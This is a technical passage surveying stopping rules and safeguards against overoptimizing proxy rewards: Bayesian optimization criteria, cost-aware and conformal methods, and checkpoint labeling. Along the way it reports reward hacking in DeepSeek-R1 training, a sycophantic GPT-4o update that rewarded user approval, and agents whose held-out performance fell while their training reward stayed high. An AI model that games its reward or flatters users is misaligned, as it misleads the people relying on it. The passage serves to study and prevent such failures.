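where **K** holds the covariances between the measured points, **k** holds their covariances with the new point, and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. The variance depends on where the lab measured but not on the results. Surprising results widen the margins only if they lead the lab to change the kernel's settings.

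The lab then picks the next point. One popular method is to pick the point with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the prediction plus a margin. Another is to pick the point with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best value so far, counting cases where it doesn't as zero.

Most searches repeat this until they have used up a fixed budget. *Optimization, fast and slow* (2018) argues that choosing the budget takes expertise, since a small one misses easy improvements and a large one wastes measurements. It also criticizes rules that stop when the next point looks unlikely to improve much on the best one so far. These rules compare only those two points, so a search can stop after one small refinement while whole regions remain unexplored.

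### Stopping when the remaining gain is smaller than the noise

Engineers often use Bayesian optimization to choose hyperparameters, the settings of a machine-learning program that they fix before training. They want a low error on new data but can measure only the error on a validation set, so even the measured value is a proxy.

*Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) bases a stopping rule on this gap. Let *e* be the largest difference, over all settings, between the validation error and the error on new data, and let *r* be the remaining regret on the validation error. The chosen setting's error on new data is then at most 2*e* + *r* above the best possible. Once *r* is about as small as *e*, reducing *r* further may achieve little.

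The engineer can't observe either quantity and has to estimate both. If higher scores are better, *r* is at most

highest upper bound at any point − highest lower bound at a tested point

provided that the surrogate's bounds hold. To estimate *e*, Makarova and colleagues use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part a model trained on the others. The results vary between parts, and this variation shows how noisy their average is. With ten parts, the variance of the average is about 0.21 times the variance between parts. If the parts' error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the search stops when the bound on *r* falls below √0.21 × 2 ≈ 0.9 points.

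This substitution makes the rule practical but weakens its justification. The inequality requires the largest error across all settings, whereas cross-validation estimates the typical error at one setting.

Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets with two standard learning methods. Compared with a full run of 200 measurements, it cut the running time by 32% for random forests and 14% for XGBoost, and raised the test error by 0.3% to 0.4% in relative terms. Stopping after ten measurements without improvement cut the time by 84% but raised the test error by 3% to 5%. Some searches that stopped early had a lower test error than the full run, because searching further overfitted the validation data.

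When cross-validation takes too much compute, the engineer can choose a tolerance for *r* directly. With a tolerance of 0.01 on a set of neural-network benchmarks, all 200 searches stopped, but 20% of them had a true regret above the tolerance. The researchers fitted the surrogate to the best 50% of the measurements, because using only the best 20% gave a bound that was typically the tightest but also the most likely to be too low.

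### Stopping when a design is probably good enough

The gap between the bounds can stay wide even after the lab has found the best design. Suppose one design has a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.9, and every other design has an upper bound below 0.7. If the bounds hold, the first design is the best and its regret is zero. But the gap is still 0.2, because that design has both the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, so a lab with a tolerance of 0.1 would keep measuring.

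Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, avoids this by estimating the probability that a design is good enough. The lab chooses a tolerance ε (which is unrelated to the proxy error written as ε in earlier sections) and a risk δ. The search stops when some design is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ under the surrogate. To estimate this probability, the program does the following:

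1. Draw a whole function at random from the surrogate. It does this approximately, by drawing a function from the prior and then correcting it to fit the measurements.
2. Find the function's highest point by gradient ascent from several promising starting points.
3. Check whether the candidate design is within ε of that highest point.
4. Repeat, and calculate the share of draws in which it is.

Each draw requires an optimization, so the program uses only as many as it needs. It starts with 64 draws and calculates a confidence interval for the true probability. If the interval excludes the threshold, the program decides whether to stop. Otherwise, it increases the number of draws by half and tries again.

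With δ = 5%, Wilson allows a 2.5% chance that the design isn't good enough and 2.5% for sampling errors, so the threshold is 97.5%. If only 32 of 64 draws succeed, the lab can safely continue. But 64 successes out of 64 aren't enough to stop, because a true probability of exactly 97.5% would produce that result about 20% of the time. The intervals must be wide because the program repeats the test after every measurement, and the chances of a false stop must total at most 2.5% across all the tests.

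Wilson proved that the search will eventually stop and return a good enough design with probability at least 1 − δ, if the surrogate is right and the search would eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. The experiments supported this, with 96% to 100% of searches succeeding on six problems where the surrogate had the correct settings. The typical search took between 17 measurements (in two dimensions) and 235 (in six dimensions with noise). Wilson tuned the threshold of the confidence-gap rule to reach the target success rate, and under that rule the typical search on the three noisy problems used its whole budget.

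### A certificate for upper-confidence search

A search that always measures the point with the highest upper bound can use a test that takes much less computation. If the bounds hold, the best point is worth at most its own upper bound, which is no higher than the chosen point's. The chosen point is worth at least its lower bound, so its regret is at most twice its margin. The lab can stop when twice the margin falls below ε.

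The usual margin is very wide because it has to hold at every point at once. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the search picks the next point before measuring it, so the lower bound at that point needs a much smaller margin. In one of their four-dimensional examples, the margin for this lower bound at step 20 is 3.7 standard deviations instead of 10.2. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this lowers the regret bound from about 0.2 to 0.14.

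The test is still hard to meet. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search in this example would have to continue until the standard deviation at the next point fell to about 0.007. The guarantee also assumes that the true objective is a random draw from the Gaussian process, with known limits on how steep it can be.

### The price of another measurement

None of the rules so far accounts for the cost of a measurement. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) connects Bayesian optimization to *Pandora's box*, a problem in economics that does. You have several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known distribution of possible rewards. You can open boxes one at a time and stop whenever you like, but you keep only the best reward you have found.

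Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979. Each box has a *reservation value*, also called its Gittins index, which is the number *g* for which

average of max(0, reward − *g*) = cost of opening the box

If you already have a reward equal to a box's reservation value *g*, you gain nothing on average by opening the box. When the rewards are independent, the best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when your best reward is at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box.

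In the running example, suppose the designer has a good answer worth 0.8, and the top-scoring answer is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Checking the top-scoring answer costs 0.05. Its reservation value solves 0.5 × (1 − *g*) = 0.05, so *g* = 0.9. This is higher than 0.8, so the designer should check, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the check cost 0.15, the reservation value would be 0.7, and the designer should return the good answer without checking.

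A check that costs 0.05 is worthwhile when the chance that the top-scoring answer is genuine is above 25%. Without a check, the designer should choose it only if that chance is above 80%. The damage an exploit would cause doesn't affect the reservation value. Even if returning an exploit were worth −20, the designer would find out before returning it and use the good answer instead. This requires the check to be harmless, which is true of reading an answer but not of testing a drug on a patient.

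In Weitzman's problem you must open a box before taking it, but the designer could return the top-scoring answer without checking it. If an exploit is worth 0, skipping the check is better only when the answer has more than about a 94% chance of being genuine.

Uncertainty about an answer's value raises its reservation value, whereas pessimistic rules penalize uncertainty. If checking costs 0.05, an answer that is certainly worth 0.85 has a reservation value of 0.8. A risky answer with an average value of 0.5 can have a higher reservation value, in which case the designer should check it first. The designer can keep a good result and discard a bad one, losing only the cost of the check.

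### Applying the rule to a surrogate

In Bayesian optimization, each measurement also changes the predictions for similar designs, so the boxes aren't independent and Weitzman's proof of optimality no longer applies. Xie and colleagues recalculate every reservation value from the surrogate after each measurement.

In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when no untested design has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that if the search picks its measurements using either reservation values or expected improvement per unit of cost, the expected total of regret and measurement costs is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first measurement. This holds because every later measurement has an expected improvement at least equal to its cost.

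This is a modest guarantee, similar to guaranteeing a result no worse than the reference policy. It also limits spending. If the best design is expected to beat the first one by 0.5 and each measurement costs 0.05, the search will make at most 11 measurements on average. Like Wilson's guarantee, it assumes that the surrogate is right.

The rule looks only one measurement ahead, so it can stop too early. Suppose the lab has a design worth 0.8, and a second design has a 50% chance of being worth 1 but costs 0.15 to measure. The second design's expected improvement is 0.1, less than the cost, so the rule stops. Suppose also that a third design can't beat 0.8, but measuring it costs only 0.01 and would reveal whether the second is worth 1. Measuring the third design first, and the second only if it is revealed to be worth 1, gains 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.015 on average. The rule ignores this option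 because the third design has no expected improvement.

Looking further ahead seems to matter most when measurement costs are low. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tests the one-step rule in searches that can pause a training run and resume it later. A preregistered comparison established that the one-step rule was no worse than the alternative in 10 of 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, including 7 of the 9 with the highest costs. It did not establish this for any combination at the lowest cost.

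The cost-aware rule requires the lab to express costs and results in the same units. If the lab would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise accuracy by 0.01, each second costs 0.00001 of accuracy. Xie and colleagues ignore any signal to stop during the first 20 measurements, because the surrogate's settings change a lot early on. In searches with many variables, they average the signal over 20 steps, because the program may miss the design with the highest expected improvement and signal a stop while some designs are still worth testing.

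They compared seven stopping rules on 35 hyperparameter-tuning tasks, scoring each by its regret plus its costs. Their rule was among the best three on 21 to 28 of the tasks, depending on the cost and the search method. But simple rules that stop when progress stalls did better on two of three datasets in a separate benchmark for neural-network design.

### When the surrogate learns the wrong settings

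A lab rarely knows the right length scale, so most programs estimate it from the measurements. Wang and colleagues tested several rules on functions drawn from a Gaussian process, first giving the surrogate the correct settings and then having it estimate them from the measurements. The table shows the average number of measurements when the search stopped, followed by the share of searches that had found a design within 0.1 of the best, for which the target was 95%.

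| Problem | Settings | Wang and colleagues' rule | Wilson's rule | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | Known | 77 (100%) | 6 (98%) | 10 (100%) |
| 2 dimensions | Learned | 29 (94%) | 6 (88%) | 6 (88%) |
| 6 dimensions | Known | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) | 40 (100%) |
| 6 dimensions | Learned | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) | 10 (18%) |

In the last row, Wilson's rule stopped after about eight measurements, including the five at preset points that began every search. That is far too few to learn how quickly a function changes in six dimensions. The surrogate was presumably too smooth, so its estimated uncertainty was small. All the searches that used their full budget of 512 measurements succeeded, so stopping too soon caused the failures.

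The rule from Wang and colleagues did better mainly because its bound is loose. With the correct settings, it used 483 of the 512 measurements, while Wilson's rule met the target with 14. The extra measurements helped when the settings were wrong, but the success rate was still well below 95%. On two real tuning tasks, the rule from Wang and colleagues succeeded 76% and 78% of the time, compared with 60% and 62% for Wilson's, and used about half of the budget.

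A better stopping rule can't fix a search that has gone wrong. On a standard six-dimensional test function, Wilson found that 33% of searches overestimated the function's smoothness and settled on a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the true minimum of −3.32. Even a rule given the true values succeeded in only 67% of searches, because the others never measured a good enough point. The misses were small, since a tolerance slightly above 0.1 would have counted nearly all the searches as successes.

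Wilson recommends starting with priors that favor short length scales and large variances, so that the surrogate's uncertainty is less likely to shrink too early. Averaging over many plausible settings can also help. Wilson also advises setting a large fixed budget, because a bad surrogate can instead make a search run far too long.

### Widening the bounds

Learning the settings doesn't help if no setting fits the true objective. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true objective is within a distance *m*, at every point, of some function that the surrogate can represent. Each measurement can then mislead the surrogate by up to *m*. After *t* measurements, they widen the margin at each point by

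*m* × √*t* × the surrogate's standard deviation ÷ the noise's standard deviation

With this correction, the total regret over *T* measurements has two parts. The first is the usual regret, which grows more slowly than *T* for common smooth kernels, so its average per measurement shrinks toward zero. The second is proportional to *m* × *T* times a factor that grows slowly for smooth kernels, so the average total regret per measurement doesn't shrink to zero.

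No algorithm can avoid a total loss proportional to *m* × *T*, where *T* is the number of measurements. Suppose the true objective is 0 everywhere except at a single point, where it is *m*. A search over a continuous range of designs will almost certainly never measure that point, so every measurement returns 0 and falls short of the maximum by *m*. If *m* is 0.05, the total loss after 200 measurements is 10.

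This also limits how small a tolerance the lab can choose. If the lab measures the same design *t* times, the surrogate's standard deviation there is about the noise's standard deviation divided by √*t*. The formula then widens the margin by about *m*, or by more if the lab spreads its measurements over several designs. The gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound therefore can't fall below about 2*m*. With *m* = 0.05, a lab that uses these wider bounds and waits for a gap below 0.1 will never stop.

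The lab usually doesn't know *m*. Bogunovic and Krause give a second algorithm that doesn't need it. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the last, and always measures the remaining design about which the surrogate is most uncertain. After each round, it discards designs whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, then starts again from the prior with the designs that remain. It may discard the best design, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good, and its total regret is almost as low as it would be if *m* were given. But the regret guarantee still contains *m*, so the lab can't use it to calculate how much regret remains and decide whether to stop.

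Laidlaw and colleagues thought the strong assumption of a limit at every point rarely fits a proxy. The assumption is easier to defend for a physical quantity that varies smoothly than for a reward model with exploits.

### Bounds that stay valid at any stopping time

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, construct bounds that don't require the prior to be right. With probability at least 95%, their *confidence sequence* contains the whole true function at every step of the search, so it remains valid even if the lab decides when to stop by looking at the results.

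For each possible function, they divide its prior probability by its posterior probability. They keep the function as long as this ratio is below 20, or in other words, until the data have cut its probability to one-twentieth of what it was. The proof takes three steps:

1. For the true function, the ratio starts at 1.
2. Whatever the ratio is now, its expected value after the next measurement is the same. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.
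3. A martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is Ville's inequality.

So the chance of ever discarding the true function is at most 5%. Suppose the designer in the running example assigns a prior probability of only 1% to the top-scoring answer being an exploit. An ordinary 95% Bayesian set would exclude that possibility from the start, but the confidence sequence keeps it until its probability falls below 0.05%.

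In one experiment, Neiswanger and Ramdas drew a function using a length scale of 1 but gave the surrogate a length scale of 3. After three measurements, the surrogate's ordinary bounds were narrow and wrong, and they were still wrong after 60. The new bounds were very wide at first and narrowed as data came in. In a search for a function's minimum using a wrong prior, the ordinary method kept measuring near 10 and missed the minimum near −3, while the method with the new bounds found it. When the prior was right, both methods found the minimum, but the ordinary one was faster.

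A lab could use these bounds in the confidence-gap rule and stop when the gap falls below its tolerance. The regret would then be within the tolerance with probability at least 95%, even if the prior is wrong. The lab would need more measurements before stopping, because the bounds are wider. Neiswanger and Ramdas didn't test this rule, since their searches ran for a fixed number of steps.

The lab must still limit which functions it considers possible, because otherwise it could infer nothing about neighboring points from a measurement. Neiswanger and Ramdas did this indirectly in their experiments, by comparing the posterior with a slightly wider prior. This narrows the bounds but gives up some of the protection.

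The guarantee also requires a correct noise model. When the real noise was larger than in the surrogate, the new bounds sometimes did not contain the true function. Raising the ratio to the power 0.75 fixed this in the example tested. With this change, the lab discards a function only when the original ratio reaches about 54, instead of 20.

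## Setting the parameters in practice

In the running example, anyone can choose good parameters by looking up the true values in the table, but with a real proxy the designer has to estimate those values.

The designer needs no trusted labels to score any number of outputs with the proxy, or to calculate density ratios, coverage and KL divergence if both policies' probabilities are available. But measuring the proxy's errors does require trusted labels, and for some parameters those labels must be on optimized outputs, which exist only after some optimization.

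| Parameter | What the designer has to estimate | Where trusted labels are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Angle θ | True values of all states and actions, weighted equally | Everywhere, including cases the reference policy rarely produces |
| Sample cap N | True value at each level of the proxy's ranking | Reference outputs, especially high-scoring ones |
| Fraction q | Average overestimate *k* | Reference outputs |
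| Chi-squared weight β | Mean squared error, and coverage of a comparison policy | Reference outputs |
| Correlation *r* | Correlation between proxy and true value | Reference outputs |
| KL weight β | Results of trial runs at several weights | Optimized outputs |
| Margin *c* | Noise in the labels, and any bias they share | Existing data for noise, optimized outputs for bias |
| Ensemble weight λ | How well disagreement predicts error | Optimized outputs |
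| Probability *p* of an exploit | Share of top-scoring outputs that are exploits | Optimized outputs |
| Tolerance and cost in Bayesian optimization | The lab's own priorities | None, though the surrogate's settings need measurements |

A designer can set q or a chi-squared weight before optimizing, because the guarantees for these rules limit the error on optimized outputs based on the error on reference outputs. Developers usually set a KL weight by trial and error instead.

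Proxies tend to be less accurate on optimized outputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the early models, 70% for answers that an earlier reward model had selected (typically from 16 candidates), and 67% for answers from models trained with reinforcement learning.

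### When the sample contains no disaster

Suppose a designer labels 1,000 reference outputs and finds no disasters. If each output has probability *p* of being a disaster, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at *p* ≈ 0.3%. So the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is about 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of labels.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any output 100 times as likely, so its disaster rate could be as high as 30%. To cap that rate at 1%, the designer would need either to collect about 30,000 labels with no disaster or to raise q to 0.3.

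The upper bound also helps in choosing q. Suppose 100 labeled answers in the running example include no exploit. The 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is then 3%, and each exploit loses at most 1 point, so the designer should use *k* = 0.03 instead of zero. This gives q = 0.11, the best choice. But the bound can be too conservative. If the sample contains one exploit, the bound is 4.7%, which gives q = 0.5 and a lower true average.

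Choosing which answers to label can help more than labeling more of them. The designer could score 1,000 answers from the reference policy with the proxy and label only the top 20. In the running example, about ten of those would be exploits, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. But this doesn't help with outputs that the reference policy never produces.

### Labeling checkpoints along a run

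Developers can find out when a training run starts to do harm by saving the model at intervals, as *checkpoints*, and collecting trusted labels on each one. Bai and colleagues say that having crowdworkers compare checkpoints is a rigorous test but can be slow and expensive.

If *p* is the success rate and *d* is the fall to detect, the number of independent labels per checkpoint is about

15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

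This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% level. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a five-point fall from a success rate near 50%, the designer needs about 1,570 labels at each of the two checkpoints. Detecting a ten-point fall requires about 390 at each, and a two-point fall about 9,800.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. If 20% of prompts change from success to failure or back, about 620 prompts are enough to detect a five-point fall. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses this design, with 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think answering the same 76 tasks. With 76 tasks and the same 20% figure, a comparison of two checkpoints could reliably detect only changes of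 about 14 points or more.

Labeling mistakes further increase the number of labels needed. If labelers are right 75% of the time, a five-point fall looks like a fall of 2.5 points, so the designer needs four times as many labels, or about 6,300 per checkpoint. That error rate is realistic, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, roughly what you would expect from two people who are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes.

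### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and the designer labels 100 outputs from each. The typical error in each measured rate is 5 points, so the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 57.7%. A designer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will claim an improvement of nearly 8 points that doesn't exist. This is the optimizer's curse with labels in place of proxy scores, because the designer picks the checkpoint whose score gained the most from random error in one set of labels.

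In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), researchers trained a language model on simulated security tasks with four reward designs and ran 100 held-out trials every 100 steps. Held-out success eventually fell under every design, while success on the training tasks stayed high. They chose a checkpoint from step 300 of 1,000. Two designs tied at 90 successes in 100, and a second measure broke the tie by 92 to 90. The standard error at these rates is about 3 points, so the trials support stopping early more strongly than the choice between designs.

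The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of labels and measure its quality with another. *RLiD* (2026) describes a strict version, which selects checkpoints on 256 reserved puzzles and keeps a sealed set that is never used to choose a checkpoint or training method. For new variants, it also includes checking digital fingerprints of the model files before and after the final test. Fitting a smooth curve through all the checkpoints can also help, because the choice then depends on every label in the run.

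### Reward models trained on separate halves

Bai and colleagues also tried a test that needs no new labels. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized language models against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used for optimization gave clearly higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

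In the running example, suppose the second reward model gives every answer the same score as the proxy, except the exploit, which it scores at only 0.3. As N increases in best-of-N, the second model's average score peaks at N = 18. Stopping there gives an average true score of 0.631, close to the best possible 0.636. The designer should watch for a fall in the second model's average score, not just a gap between it and the proxy's, because some gap exists from the start.

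Like a reward-model ensemble, the test catches only mistakes that the models don't share, so Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive.

Later experiments show how much the warning point can vary. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) repeats the test using best-of-N and reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One type of model has only 14 adjustable coefficients, which made it less sensitive to the choice of training data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that the scores diverged only at high N on the HH-RLHF preference dataset, but from about four samples on the SHP preference dataset. A sample cap that works for one dataset may therefore be far too high for another.

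### Evaluating a policy from records

In offline reinforcement learning, the designer can't label a new policy's behavior without running it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the policy's value from data that another policy collected. The simplest way is to multiply each recorded result by a density ratio, which is the probability of the whole sequence of actions under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If each of ten actions is twice as likely under the new policy, the result is multiplied by 1,024, so a few records can determine the whole estimate. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the alternatives have hyperparameters, so the designer has to tune the evaluation method too.

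Many of these alternatives train a model to predict the total future reward from each state and action. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why ordinary testing on held-out data can choose the wrong model. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to lead to recovery or relapse, and the patient later scores 1 if they recovered and 0 if they relapsed. The correct predictions are 0.5 at the start, 1 after recovery and 0 after relapse. A tempting test compares each prediction with the next one, and the last prediction with the actual score.

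| Model | Squared error at the start | Squared error after recovery or relapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.5, then 1 or 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong (0.5, then 0.75 or 0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The wrong model looks twice as good because the test penalizes the correct one for unavoidable chance.

Van der Laan and colleagues use a tournament instead. For each pair of models, they multiply one model's signed error at each step by the difference between the two models' predictions there, then average the products. For the correct model, the errors at the start are +0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out. The wrong model's prediction is 0.25 below both the true value and its rival's prediction after recovery, and 0.25 above both after relapse. Both products are positive, so their average is above zero, which reveals the mistake. They then subtract a penalty from the absolute value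 of each average and pick the model whose largest result is smallest.

The guarantee compares the chosen model with the best candidate and holds even if no candidate is exactly right. The simplest version needs a technical condition on how the policy moves between states. Another version avoids this condition but requires estimates of the occupancy ratio. A related tournament can choose among estimates of that ratio, which could help designers who use an occupancy penalty. All of these methods assume the recorded rewards are correct, so they can't detect a bad reward function.

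A simpler signal is the value that a trained policy's own critic predicts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which applies offline reinforcement learning to deciding when to hold buses at stops, ranks hyperparameter settings by this value and then checks each policy in 100 simulated episodes. A low prediction can reveal that training failed, but a high one may only reflect the critic's errors, which the policy learned to exploit.

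*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that both the policy and the evaluation method typically need calibration with data from outside the dataset. Researchers have sometimes done this by running candidate policies in the real environment without reporting it. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses both earlier work on this practice and a protocol that first calibrates evaluation methods on policies of known quality.

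### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put an upper bound on the next one. If a lab has measured 99 errors and the next one comes from the same source, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the other 99.

Optimization breaks this argument because the optimizer's choices don't come from the same source as the earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang et al., 2022) studies a version of this problem in which a lab trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to choose new ones, so the new proteins depend on the training data. The paper's method accounts for this dependence by reweighting the measured proteins. Work in 2024 extended the method to several rounds of design.

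These methods assess a policy that the lab has already chosen. If the lab assesses many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe, it will favor those whose risk it has underestimated. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration:

1. Label outputs from a safe policy for harm.
2. Restrict the optimized policy with a number β. Each output keeps its optimized probability or gets β times its safe probability, whichever is lower. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
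3. Estimate the restricted policy's harm by weighting each labeled output by its density ratio. Include one imaginary output with the largest possible weight and the worst possible harm.
4. Start with a very small β and raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Keep the last value that passed.

Suppose the lab has 1,000 labeled outputs, all harmless, and the restricted policy has density ratios of up to 100. The labeled outputs have a total weight of about 1,000, and the imaginary output adds 100. The estimated harm is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%, compared with the earlier limit of 30% for the same data. The conformal guarantee applies to the average harm over all the samples the lab might have drawn, while the 30% limit allows for an unlucky sample.

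The guarantee requires a safe policy whose risk is within the tolerance, a limit on how bad any harm can be, and situations that don't change over time. It also allows average harm to exceed the tolerance slightly, by an amount that depends on how much one labeled output can change β. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because exact ones take too much computation. The guarantee only limits average risk across situations, so the risk could still be high for a particular kind of user.

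In a test on designing protein-like sequences, over 80% of the unrestricted policy's designs were invalid. Prinster and colleagues' method kept the share of invalid designs near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% also led to slightly better designs than no restriction, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. A tolerance that loose can save a lab money, but it would be useless if each invalid output could hurt someone.

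### What laboratories disclose

Several developers have dealt with overoptimization mainly by avoiding learned reward models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained its R1 model's reasoning with rules that check answers and formatting, and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company saw reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model, and warns that this can lower performance on complex reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only prompts whose answers a program can check, so the developers never had to train a reward model.

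Checkable rewards still need held-out tests, since the security agents also got worse on new tasks while their training success stayed high. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes training curves and all hyperparameters for its reinforcement learning runs. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's run, the reward rose steadily and the KL divergence grew. Without a trusted score, curves like these can't show whether a run has gone too far.

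Bai and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected the penalty was unnecessary, and relied partly on new data, retraining the reward model and the language model roughly every week with labels on the latest models' answers.

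OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that extensive testing can still lead to the wrong decision. OpenAI says its offline evaluations generally looked good and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. Expert testers sensed something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway. User approval was a poor check because the update had also rewarded the model for it. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which tests can block a release and keeping those tests out of training.

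### How much a wrong setting costs

The running example shows how each rule performs when the designer sets its parameter wrong. In the table, "too bold" means too many samples, too small a q or too weak a penalty. The entries are true averages, compared with 0.375 for the reference policy.

| Rule and setting | 10 times too cautious | 2 times too cautious | As set | 2 times too bold | 10 times too bold |
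|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 14 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.032 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

Setting β too high never gives a worse result than the reference policy here, but setting it ten times too low always does. The chi-squared penalty is the least sensitive to errors in β, while the KL penalty loses more than a quarter of its value when β is half of what it should be.

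Published results suggest that copying a KL weight from another project is risky. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports final weights between 0.005 and 0.1 across four training setups. For two of the models, the researchers chose the weight by testing six values from 0 to 0.2. They also retuned the weight when they varied how long they trained the reward model.

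Weakening the penalty on a schedule still requires tuning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two ways to weaken it during training, and reports that resetting the reference policy worked better than keeping the original reference and dividing β by 2, then 3, and so on. But resets add another parameter, the number of training steps between them. Longer intervals gave better results, but the researchers settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much computation.

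Yu and colleagues proposed a penalty for unfamiliar answers, and making it too weak did more harm than making it too strong. In their tests of different weights on grade-school math, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by almost 10 points compared with the best weight, while ignoring the reward model completely lowered it by only about 1 point. With a better reward model, too strong a penalty would probably do more harm.
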